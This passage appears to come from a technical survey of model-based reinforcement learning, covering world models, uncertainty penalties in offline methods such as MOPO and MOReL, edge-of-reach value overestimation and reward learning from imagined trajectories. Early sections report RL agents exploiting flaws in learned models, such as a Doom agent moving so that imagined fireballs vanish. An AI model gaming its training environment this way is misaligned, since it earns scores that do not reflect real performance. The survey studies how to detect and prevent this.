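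In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy received the dynamics model's internal state as well as the compressed frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having access to the game engine's memory and argue that it makes such tricks easy to find.

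Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The dynamics model describes the next frame as a weighted mixture of bell curves. One curve might stand for a monster that waits and another for a monster that fires. At a temperature, τ, of 1, the model draws from the mixture using the learned weights. Raising the temperature makes the weights more equal, and lowering it favours the curve with the largest weight. If waiting has a weight of 0.9 and firing 0.1, the monster fires about once in 6 draws at τ = 1.3, once in 82 at τ = 0.5, and once in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

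Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature τ | Imagined score | Real score | Imagined minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

At τ = 0.1 the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Nearly every policy survives to the end, so training does not favor policies that dodge. Imagined returns are far too high because the model leaves out the monsters' attacks, and the agent does not need to exploit a subtle flaw to get them. In the real game this agent did about as badly as random play, which scores 210 on average.

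At τ = 1.15 the imagined fireballs flew less predictably than real ones, and the agent had to learn to dodge them. Tricks that depend on steering the model's internal state probably also work less often when that state is randomly disturbed. This agent survived longer in the real game than in the model. At τ = 1.30 the imagined game became too hard to learn from, because the agent sometimes died through bad luck and its score depended less on its actions. It scored barely above the threshold of 750 in the real game.

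The gap between imagined and real scores was smallest at temperature τ = 1.30, but the policy with the highest real score came from τ = 1.15. The imagined scores could not have been used to find the best temperature either, because the highest imagined score went with the lowest real score, so finding it required real games.

The best agent learned from a model that often got the number of monsters wrong. That error evidently did little harm to the agent's dodging, but training was useless when the model left out fireballs.

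### Short trajectories from real starting points

The Doom agent trained on whole imagined games. Janner and colleagues designed an algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), that uses the model for only a few steps at a time. It works as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of neural networks to all real transitions so far. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward.
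2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and record it.
3. Pick many recorded states at random. From each, run the current policy in the model for k steps, choosing one network at random for every prediction.
4. Update the policy on these imagined steps, typically 20 to 40 times for each real step.
5. Repeat from step 2, and return to step 1 at regular intervals to refit the ensemble.

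The updates use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also trains a value function. This network estimates the return from a given state and action onwards. It makes short trajectories usable for tasks that last 1,000 steps, because it estimates the return after the last imagined step.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to match the performance of SAC alone after 3 million. To check whether MBPO learned faster because it made more updates per real step, Janner and colleagues gave SAC just as many on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but no imagined data. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual.

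Another experiment, on Hopper, varied the rollout length k. The best schedule raised k from 1 to 15 during training, but a fixed k of 1 kept much of the benefit. With 200-step rollouts, the model was accurate enough for the policy to learn, but the policy learned less well than with shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

To look for model exploitation, Janner and colleagues ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the simulator. To their surprise, the returns were highly correlated. The model also tended to underestimate real returns across their tasks, which the correlation alone could not show, because returns can be highly correlated even if the model overestimates all of them by the same amount. One plausible reason for the underestimation is that hopping and walking need balance, so a random prediction error is more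 likely to spoil a good gait than to improve it.

Errors still built up over long trajectories. Janner and colleagues replayed the actions from a real 450-step sequence 1,000 times in the model. The predictions spread further apart as the steps went on, and the regular up-and-down motion of the hops faded. The agreement in returns therefore supports training on short trajectories but does not show that long ones are reliable. MBPO also keeps acting in the simulator and refitting its model, which an offline agent can't do.

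### A small gap with a light search

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) made a similar check of an agent that plans while it acts. At every step, their planner uses the policy to propose five action sequences and runs them in the dynamics model. It adjusts each sequence once to raise its predicted return, then carries out the first action of the best one.

Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were quite small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and because replanning at every step corrects some of the model's mistakes. They add that models for other tasks may be less accurate.

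The search was also very small. The version of Dream-MPC tested here looks 15 steps ahead, so each decision takes 5 × 15 = 75 model predictions, while PlaNet, an older planner in the same comparison, uses 120,000. Because of the optimizer's curse, the gap between imagined and real returns may not stay small in larger searches. The agent also did poorly at the task, with an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000. Accurate predictions for a policy that mostly fails are weak evidence that a successful policy would not exploit the model.

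Spieler and Behnke found that the gap between estimated and real returns can change during training. On Dog Run, a harder task with a simulated dog, they examined TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a heavier search. Its value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end, so a single measurement would have misrepresented the rest of the run. When they tested a trained agent on other tasks, looking further ahead sometimes lowered the real score, which they attribute to possible inaccuracies in the model.

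### Errors that lead back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that learned models consistently overestimated rewards on four simulated control tasks. They tested the type of dynamics model that earlier Dreamer agents use, which compresses images into a list of numbers (a latent state) and predicts how the list changes. For each trained agent, they let the policy act in the model for 50 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, then replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the rewards step by step.

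The model systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. When the model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate, so the error came from letting it run on its own predictions. Part of the gap may come from replaying the actions, since a policy that saw the real states could have reacted to them. But Dreamer trains its policy on predictions made without new images, and inflated rewards in those predictions can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

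Berger and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the model's tendency to steer trajectories towards familiar states. If an imagined trajectory starts somewhere unusual, the model soon moves it into patterns that are common in the training data, whether or not the real body could make that transition. These patterns seem to coincide with successful behaviour, so the predicted rewards are high. The evidence for this tendency comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of selected trajectories, and Berger and colleagues present the tendency as an observation that still needs a formal account.

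A comparison model worked directly with joint positions and speeds, as the models in MBPO do, and its predictions became visibly unstable from unusual starting states. Unstable predictions tend to look like a robot falling over, which might explain why MBPO's models tended to underestimate returns. The Dreamer-type models overestimated them, perhaps because their predictions are pulled towards familiar states, which can make a stumbling robot look like one that is running well.

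Ensemble disagreement also misses errors because of this pull toward familiar states. Berger and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions differed more at unusual starting states, but the differences soon fell to normal levels while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. Each prediction starts from a state that looks familiar, so the networks give similar predictions even though the real body is somewhere else. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) compares a new uncertainty measure with seventeen others and likewise reports that earlier measures barely changed, or changed in the wrong direction, when imagined trajectories drifted.

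An imagined trajectory can also lose a fact that matters for the task. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam studied a similar model in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a classifier to detect from the model's latent state whether there was an obstacle. With camera images available, the classifier scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. A planner that loses track of an obstacle could rate a path that hits it as safe. This single training run shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

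### Discarding doubtful trajectories

Ensemble disagreement can still be useful where it does rise. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added it to DreamerV3, an agent with the same general type of dynamics model. They call the region where the model's predictions are reliable the knowledge boundary. Five small networks predict an encoding of the next image, and the method uses the variance of their predictions as a sign that a trajectory is leaving this region.

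The agent receives a bonus reward for reaching states where the networks disagree, which is a form of deliberate optimism. It also uses this variance to filter out doubtful imagined trajectories before updating the policy. It flags a state if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for the same number of steps into an imagined trajectory, and discards the whole trajectory if at least a quarter of its states are flagged.

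The filter compares states at the same depth because disagreement normally rises as a trajectory gets longer. A single threshold for all steps would penalise trajectories just for being long, and Liu and colleagues found that it worked less well.

In CARLA, the new agent earned an average reward of 476 after 100,000 training steps, against 375 for the original DreamerV3. It drove 502 metres, against 391. Its crash intensity was higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, but about equal per metre driven. On six control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608, and the new agent beat all seven rival methods on four of the six. The filter and the bonus each improved on DreamerV3 in CARLA when used alone.

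These are real scores, so they show that the changes helped the agents. However, the study does not systematically compare imagined and real returns, so it does not establish that the discarded trajectories were over-optimistic. Liu and colleagues also chose control tasks on which DreamerV3 did much worse from images than from exact state information, and Atari games on which it struggled. The improvement would probably be smaller on tasks where DreamerV3 already does well.

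The filter can also miss the error that Berger and colleagues describe, because it removes only trajectories that stand out from others at the same depth. If most trajectories drift towards familiar states and the networks agree about them, none stands out and the filter keeps them all. Methods that instead subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward also depend on the networks disagreeing.

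### Video that looks right

Newer dynamics models generate video so detailed that a viewer may not notice when the physics is wrong. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses "hallucination" for imagined trajectories that look plausible but depart from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang built a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on the design of Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten for testing.

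They describe three kinds of failure:

- **Perceptual:** the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Given a new maze, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of another maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalized:** the model produces a plausible future but largely ignores the agent's actions. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions between trajectories and checking whether the prediction error rises.
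- **Scene-diverging:** something impossible happens as the trajectory continues. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three come from gaps in the training data, and they propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first is how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the model's estimate of the next state shifts while the model removes noise from it. The third is how much the next state varies when the model generates it several times from different random noise. Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion.

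The test of the signals used about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames and measured accuracy as the model's improvement over a forecast that just repeats the last frame. All three signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with accuracy, so predictions tended to be worse when the signals were higher.

The signals also separated tasks on which the model failed from those on which it did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for diverging scenes. A scene counts as diverging if the model does no better than the repeated frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing by motion raises the signals in those same scenes, which may explain part of their success.

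A good result on a test that compares images does not guarantee accurate returns. In Pong, for example, the ball covers few pixels but decides the score. *MEND* (2026) reports that hallucinations become more concentrated in parts of the scene as they grow, so an average over the whole frame can understate them.

### Which real data repair the model

Hansen and Wang first tried to close the gaps with the data they already had. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames, while the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When they sampled all tasks equally, the model's predictions became more accurate and more sensitive to actions.

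For the ten unfamiliar tasks, they finetuned the model on new real trajectories, 50 per task from each source. One source used the first warning signal as a curiosity reward. The planner picked actions for which the model expected to hallucinate and carried them out in the simulator, so the new data covered the model's weak spots. Hansen and Wang then used each finetuned model to plan, looking 32 steps ahead, and measured the real score on a scale from 0 to 1. Image accuracy is in decibels, where 10 more means a tenth of the squared error:

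| New real trajectories from | Accuracy of reconstructed frames | Prediction gain over repeating the last frame | Real planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| An agent that does nothing | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
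| All sources together | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Data collected through curiosity gave about 90% of the score from expert or human data, without needing an expert. Random actions without planning scored 0.118, so even the model without finetuning was somewhat useful on unfamiliar tasks.

Data from random actions made the images far more accurate, yet the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. With data from an agent that did nothing, it fell to 0.163. The image tests used expert and human trajectories, so the models had become better at predicting frames even for skilled behaviour. Each planning score is based on only three episodes per task, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the table gives no evidence that more accurate images alone lead to better decisions.

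Hansen and Wang point out that planning mainly tests the model on the narrow set of states that lead to the goal, which random actions may seldom reach. Data collected with random actions may also contain few rewards, in which case the model would learn little about which states are worth reaching. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of the scene.

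## Experiments on penalising uncertain predictions

An offline learner cannot collect new real trajectories to correct its dynamics model, so most offline methods rely on pessimism. How well this works depends on the estimate of the model's uncertainty, which usually comes from an ensemble.

### How an ensemble estimates what it does not know

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential version of these ensembles in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), trains five neural networks. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, whose width represents aleatoric uncertainty. Each network trains on its own copy of the dataset, made by drawing transitions at random with replacement until the copy is as large as the original, so some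 transitions repeat and about 37% are left out.

To rate a sequence of actions, PETS runs it 20 times in the model. In one variant, each run keeps one network from start to finish, which makes it possible to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network's runs end at positions 4 and 6, and another's end at 9 and 11. The variance within each network is 1, which is the aleatoric part. The averages are 5 and 10, and their variance of 6.25 is the epistemic part.

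PETS picks the actions with the highest average reward over all runs, without penalising either kind of uncertainty, and it keeps collecting real data. On four simulated control tasks, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest. Single probabilistic networks and ensembles of deterministic networks came next, and a single deterministic network came last. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed about an eighth as many real steps as SAC.

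Resampling the data makes the networks disagree only about things the data contain. If the maze recordings include a single collision with the wall, each of the five networks has a 63% chance of training on it. The chance that some networks train on it and others do not is nearly 90%, so they will probably disagree about the wall. If the recordings include no collision, neither does any resampled copy, so all five networks may predict that "west" works. A network's predicted spread is also unreliable here because, as Chua and colleagues point out, it can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data.

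### MOPO: subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted the short-trajectory algorithm of Janner and colleagues to fixed datasets. Model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO) works as follows:

1. Train seven networks on the dataset, each predicting a normal distribution for the next state and reward. Keep the five with the lowest error on held-out transitions.
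2. Start from a recorded state and run the current policy in the model for a few steps, choosing one network at random for each step.
3. Replace each predicted reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u estimates the model's error and λ is the penalty weight.
4. Update the policy with SAC on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The guarantee requires u(s, a) to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. The weight λ must also be large enough to convert that error into lost return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u measures the share of misplaced probability, λ = γ/(1−γ) is enough. At γ = 0.9, this gives λ = 9. The weight is this large because one wrong transition can eliminate all later reward.

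Let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the imagined trajectories of a policy π. Under these conditions, the penalised return Ĵ(π) − λU(π) never exceeds the real return J(π), so over-optimism is impossible. The policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return then satisfies, for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue π by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). U should be small for the policy that collected the data, so π̂ should do nearly as well as that policy or better. The guarantee is weak when π is an excellent policy that goes far from the data.

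The working algorithm does not meet the condition on u. For u, it uses the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts, an estimate that Yu and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. They set λ by hand, mostly at 1 or 5. Raising λ can compensate for an estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere. But it cannot help at the wall if all the networks predict a way through with small standard deviations, because u is then close to zero and the penalty stays small after u is multiplied by λ.

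Descriptions of MOPO are often unclear about which kind of uncertainty it penalises. The original penalty used the spread predicted by the networks, which formally represents aleatoric uncertainty, although it may also grow where data are scarce. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods of this type as typically epistemic uncertainty, estimated from ensemble disagreement.

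### A prevented error and a missed shortcut

Suppose the maze has a door that nobody tried in the recordings. The agent can go west through the door or north along the corridor. The model predicts a return of 0.81 for west and 0.31 for north. The discounted sum of u is 0.6 for west and 0.1 for north, so the penalised returns are 0.81 − 0.6λ and 0.31 − 0.1λ, which are equal at λ = 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Score for west | Score for north | Choice | Real return if the door is locked | Real return if the door is open |
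|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | West | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | West | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 0.11 | North | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A weight of λ = 2 prevents an error that would lose 0.31 if the door is locked, but it rejects the better action and loses 0.50 if the door is open. The dataset is identical in both cases, so no choice of λ can be right for both. For an agent that gets stuck at a locked door, going west is better on average if the door has more than about a 39% chance of being open. With λ = 2 and the value of u given here, the agent goes north even if that chance is 90%.

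### MOReL: stopping at the edge of the known region

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold instead of a gradual penalty:

1. Train four networks on the dataset, with different starting weights and different orderings of the data.
2. For each state and action, find the largest distance between any two networks' predicted next states.
3. If that distance exceeds a threshold, label the state and action unknown. Otherwise, label them known.
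4. Change the model so that any unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step.
5. Train the policy in the changed model.

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted return after entering HALT is −10. Reaching the maze's goal is worth at most 1, so a policy that needs an unknown action to get there scores far worse than one that stays in the corridor.

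The guarantee assumes that, for every state and action labelled known, the model misplaces at most a share α of the probability. If rewards lie between −R and R, κ equals R, and the starting states are known, the return in the changed model exceeds the real return by at most 2γRα/(1−γ)². With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.18.

The agent may still lose return because the best policy uses unknown actions. If training finds the best policy in the changed model, the loss is at most

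4γRα/(1−γ)² + [2R/(1−γ)] × E[γ^T],

where T is the step at which the truly best policy first takes an unknown action, and E denotes an average. With the same numbers, the first term is 0.36. If the best policy stays in known territory until step 30, the second term is 0.85. If it leaves at step 2, the second term is 16.2, out of a possible range of 20, so the bound promises very little. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid this kind of loss, apart from a logarithmic factor. Some good actions are simply missing from the data.

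The practical test again uses ensemble disagreement instead of a proven error limit, so it would label the wall known if all four networks agreed about it. It can also label accurate predictions unknown. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty helps here because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states without being stopped.

Later methods have varied both designs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain trajectories with a future reward of zero instead of a large negative one. Zero is pessimistic only if continuing would usually earn more. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) keeps MOPO's gradual penalty but applies it to epistemic uncertainty.

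### Training with and without the safeguards

Yu and colleagues trained the same algorithm with different penalties on two standard datasets and two harder tasks. In one of the harder tasks, HalfCheetah had to jump although the recorded agent had only learned to run. In the other, the four-legged Ant had to run at 30 degrees to the direction in the recordings. The table shows average real returns:

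| Task | No penalty | Predicted spread (MOPO) | Ensemble disagreement | True model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah running | 6,409 | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,984 |
| Walker2d walking | 1,421 | 1,916 | 1,924 | not available |
| HalfCheetah jumping | −981 | 4,017 | 3,577 | 3,819 |
| Ant running at 30° | 19 | 2,531 | 2,256 | not available |

The penalty had a very large effect when the task departed from the recordings, but none on ordinary running. Without it, the jumping results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625. The column for true model error uses simulator information that a real offline learner would not have. Its scores are close to MOPO's, so a perfect error estimate would have added little on these tasks.

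Even with the penalty, MOPO's ability to generalise was limited. When Ant had to run at 45 degrees, MOPO scored 2,571, while the best recorded trajectory scored 3,169. At 60 degrees the scores were 841 and 1,954, and at 90 degrees they were −503 and 839.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with ordinary planning in the same kind of model. Ordinary planning often matched the best offline methods that used no dynamics model, but after a few hundred updates its real return fell on three of the four robots. MOReL kept improving almost steadily. Its return in the changed model tracked the real return and never substantially exceeded it, which is direct evidence that changing the model limited over-optimism.

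Most later studies use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets whose scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. "Random" datasets come from an untrained policy and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Mixed" datasets contain everything recorded during training, and "medium-expert" ones combine medium and expert data. MOReL averaged 64 on twelve such datasets, against 37 for MOPO. MOReL uses a threshold and MOPO a gradual penalty, but the gap can't be attributed to that difference alone, because the algorithms differ in other ways and MOReL's scores come from a newer version of the datasets with better data.

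### How well penalties track real errors

The guarantees depend on the error estimate, so *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) checked six such estimates against the simulator. One test used recordings from policies that had not supplied the training data. To test directly for exploitation of the model, Lu and colleagues also trained policies in it without a penalty and selected the five whose imagined returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed the imagined steps in the simulator and measured how far each predicted next state was from the real one.

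The table gives rank correlations between the estimate and the squared error. A value of 1 would mean that the estimate put all errors in the right order:

| Error estimate | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
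| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the networks' disagreement with the spread they predict, did slightly better than the estimates in MOPO and MOReL. On HalfCheetah, all three became less reliable for exploiting policies, the ones that most need penalising. An estimate based on the variance of the networks' log-likelihoods had a correlation of only 0.04 there.

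The model's errors came in spikes instead of growing steadily, and an imagined trajectory could return to valid states after a spike. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the uncertainty estimates detected the largest errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.93 at detecting the largest 1% of errors. But such errors are rare, and the average precision was only 0.25, so many of the predictions it flagged would be false alarms. A penalty that catches the worst predictions therefore also lowers the value of many sound ones.

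Detecting the 10% of steps farthest from the data was harder, with a score of 0.79, than detecting the 10% with the largest errors, which scored 0.90. Networks can represent very different inputs in nearly the same way, so an ensemble may assign low uncertainty to inputs far from anything in the dataset. This can hide errors, as at the wall, but Lu and colleagues also see an advantage, because the model predicts some unfamiliar steps accurately and a policy can learn from them. A method that penalised all unfamiliar behaviour would lose that benefit.

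They then combined the ensemble standard deviation with longer trajectories of 20 steps and a penalty weight that was adjusted automatically during training. With one setting for all datasets, the average score on D4RL was 49.0, 43% higher than in their own runs of MOPO. Tuning each dataset separately raised the average to 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score rose from 25 to 106 with trajectories of 43 steps and a penalty weight of 39. However, the tuning relied on tests in the simulator, which an agent confined to its dataset could not run.

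### Over-optimism with perfect dynamics

If penalties work by countering model errors, a perfect model should need none. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The uncertainty of a perfect model is zero, so all penalties based on it vanish and the methods become identical. The table averages D4RL scores over the medium, mixed and medium-expert datasets. MOBILE is a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is an alternative that Sims and colleagues propose:

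| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The cause is how these methods use short trajectories. The value function learns the value of a state from the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can appear only at the last step of an imagined trajectory, because no policy can reach them sooner from a recorded state. Training uses their values to update the values of earlier states but never updates the edge-of-reach values themselves.

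For example, a value network might start with an arbitrary value of 5 for a maze cell that the agent can reach only at the last step, although no real return in the maze exceeds 1. With γ = 0.9, the cell before it gets a value of 4.5, and the one before that 4.05. The agent then heads for the overvalued cell. The trajectory always ends on arrival, so the agent never takes an action there that could reveal the mistake. Since one network estimates all values, raising the values of nearby cells can also raise the value of the overvalued cell, which then raises theirs again.

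To confirm this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple environment in which an agent moves across a plane. They cut the agent's trajectories from 30 steps to 10 and gave it perfect dynamics. The estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Supplying the correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states seen in training, solved the problem.

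"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" reports similar value growth on D4RL with learned models. Inflated rewards could have caused this growth only if they were around 100 million, but the rewards in the imagined trajectories stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Penalties for model uncertainty still helped on these tasks, apparently because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also common.

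RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. This applies pessimism to the value function instead of the dynamics model. The networks' estimates tend to differ for states whose values they never updated, so the correction affects those states even when the dynamics model is perfect.

Model errors can still matter despite these results. Sims and colleagues note that models for the main offline benchmarks are already very accurate, and that other environments may combine both problems. Berger and colleagues found inflated rewards in models that work from images. But a better score after adding an uncertainty penalty does not by itself show that the policy had been exploiting the dynamics model.

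### Averaging over plausible models

The door example suggests an alternative to pessimism. Suppose trying a locked door adds only four steps before the agent takes the corridor. Its return is then 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 instead of 0, and trying the door is worthwhile on average if it has more than about an 18% chance of being open, compared with 39% for an agent that gets stuck. The agent can only benefit if its policy remembers that the door was locked.

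Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, train policies to maximise average return over many plausible models. They first illustrate the idea with two slot-machine arms and 100 pulls. The recorded data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always pulls that arm and wins about 50 times. Another agent tries the unknown arm ten times and then keeps to the better one. It wins about 90 times if the unknown arm pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 times if that arm pays out 10% of the time, which is only about four fewer wins than the penalised agent gets.

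The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and treats each as one possible version of the environment. Unlike PETS and MOPO, it trains a policy with memory, and it uses the same network for a whole imagined trajectory so that the policy can learn to work out which version it is in. It does not penalise uncertainty, but it stops an imagined trajectory when the networks' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalise stopping, and it uses the value function to estimate the remaining return.

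Imagined trajectories often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Long trajectories reduce the effect of errors in the value function, because the estimated value after H steps is multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 adds 9.5 to the estimated return after five steps but only 0.76 after 256. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that trajectories stopped sooner, the average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the policies' actual returns. This fits the edge-of-reach explanation and shows that short trajectories can cause over-optimism even though they limit compounding errors.

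The same study added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. The table shows average scores on four groups of tasks, with each penalty scaled by the average uncertainty in the dataset:

| Task group | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
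| Ant in a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties clearly hurt performance. But the comparison somewhat favours λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without a penalty. The averages also obscure large gains on individual datasets. With the best penalty, Hopper's score rose from 54 to 106 on medium data and from 25 to 48 on random data.

Memory helped less than the slot-machine example might suggest. Removing it lowered the score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and raised it slightly on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data. Memory was essential for the ant in the maze, where removing it lowered the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

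### Which datasets favour which approach

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with other methods on 33 datasets and grouped the results by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much of the environment it covered:

| Recorded behaviour | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

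NEUBAY did well when the recorded behaviour left room for improvement and was varied enough to support a useful model. On Walker2d's random data, it scored 34, against a previous best of 28. On a hammering task for a robot hand, it raised the best score from 5 to 14. Pessimistic methods outperformed it most often when the recordings showed fairly good behaviour but little variety. On Hopper's medium data, the best of them scored 111, compared with NEUBAY's 54.

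The best pessimistic method with a dynamics model also had higher overall averages than NEUBAY, scoring 83.6 to 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL, and 64.9 to 28.8 on the ant mazes. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY made its maze results worse, so the pessimistic method's advantage there must come from something other than a simple uncertainty penalty.

Averaging over models does not remove errors that all the models share. If all 100 networks predict a way through the wall, the policy trains only in mazes where that route works. When it hits the real wall, its memory records the collision, but the policy has never practised what to do next.

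The approach also relies on the agent being able to try things safely after training. A maze agent that finds a door locked loses a few steps, but a wrong dose could kill a patient. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety matters more than average performance.

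## Studies that learn rewards from labelled imagined behaviour

The offline methods above learn from recorded or hand-written rewards. If people must also teach the agent the reward, a dynamics model makes it possible to ask them about behaviour that nobody has tried. In 2019, Reddy and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), and tested it with simulated users. Later studies used human labellers, pairwise comparisons and users who drive inside the dynamics model.

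### How ReQueST chooses what to ask

ReQueST works as follows:

1. Collect real trajectories without a person involved, for example by acting at random. Fit a generative model that gives a probability p(τ) to any trajectory τ. It combines a distribution over starting states with a dynamics model.
2. Search for imagined trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. Show them to the user, who marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
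4. Retrain the reward model on all labels so far. Return to step 2 until the user is satisfied with its predictions.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the dynamics model and the reward model.

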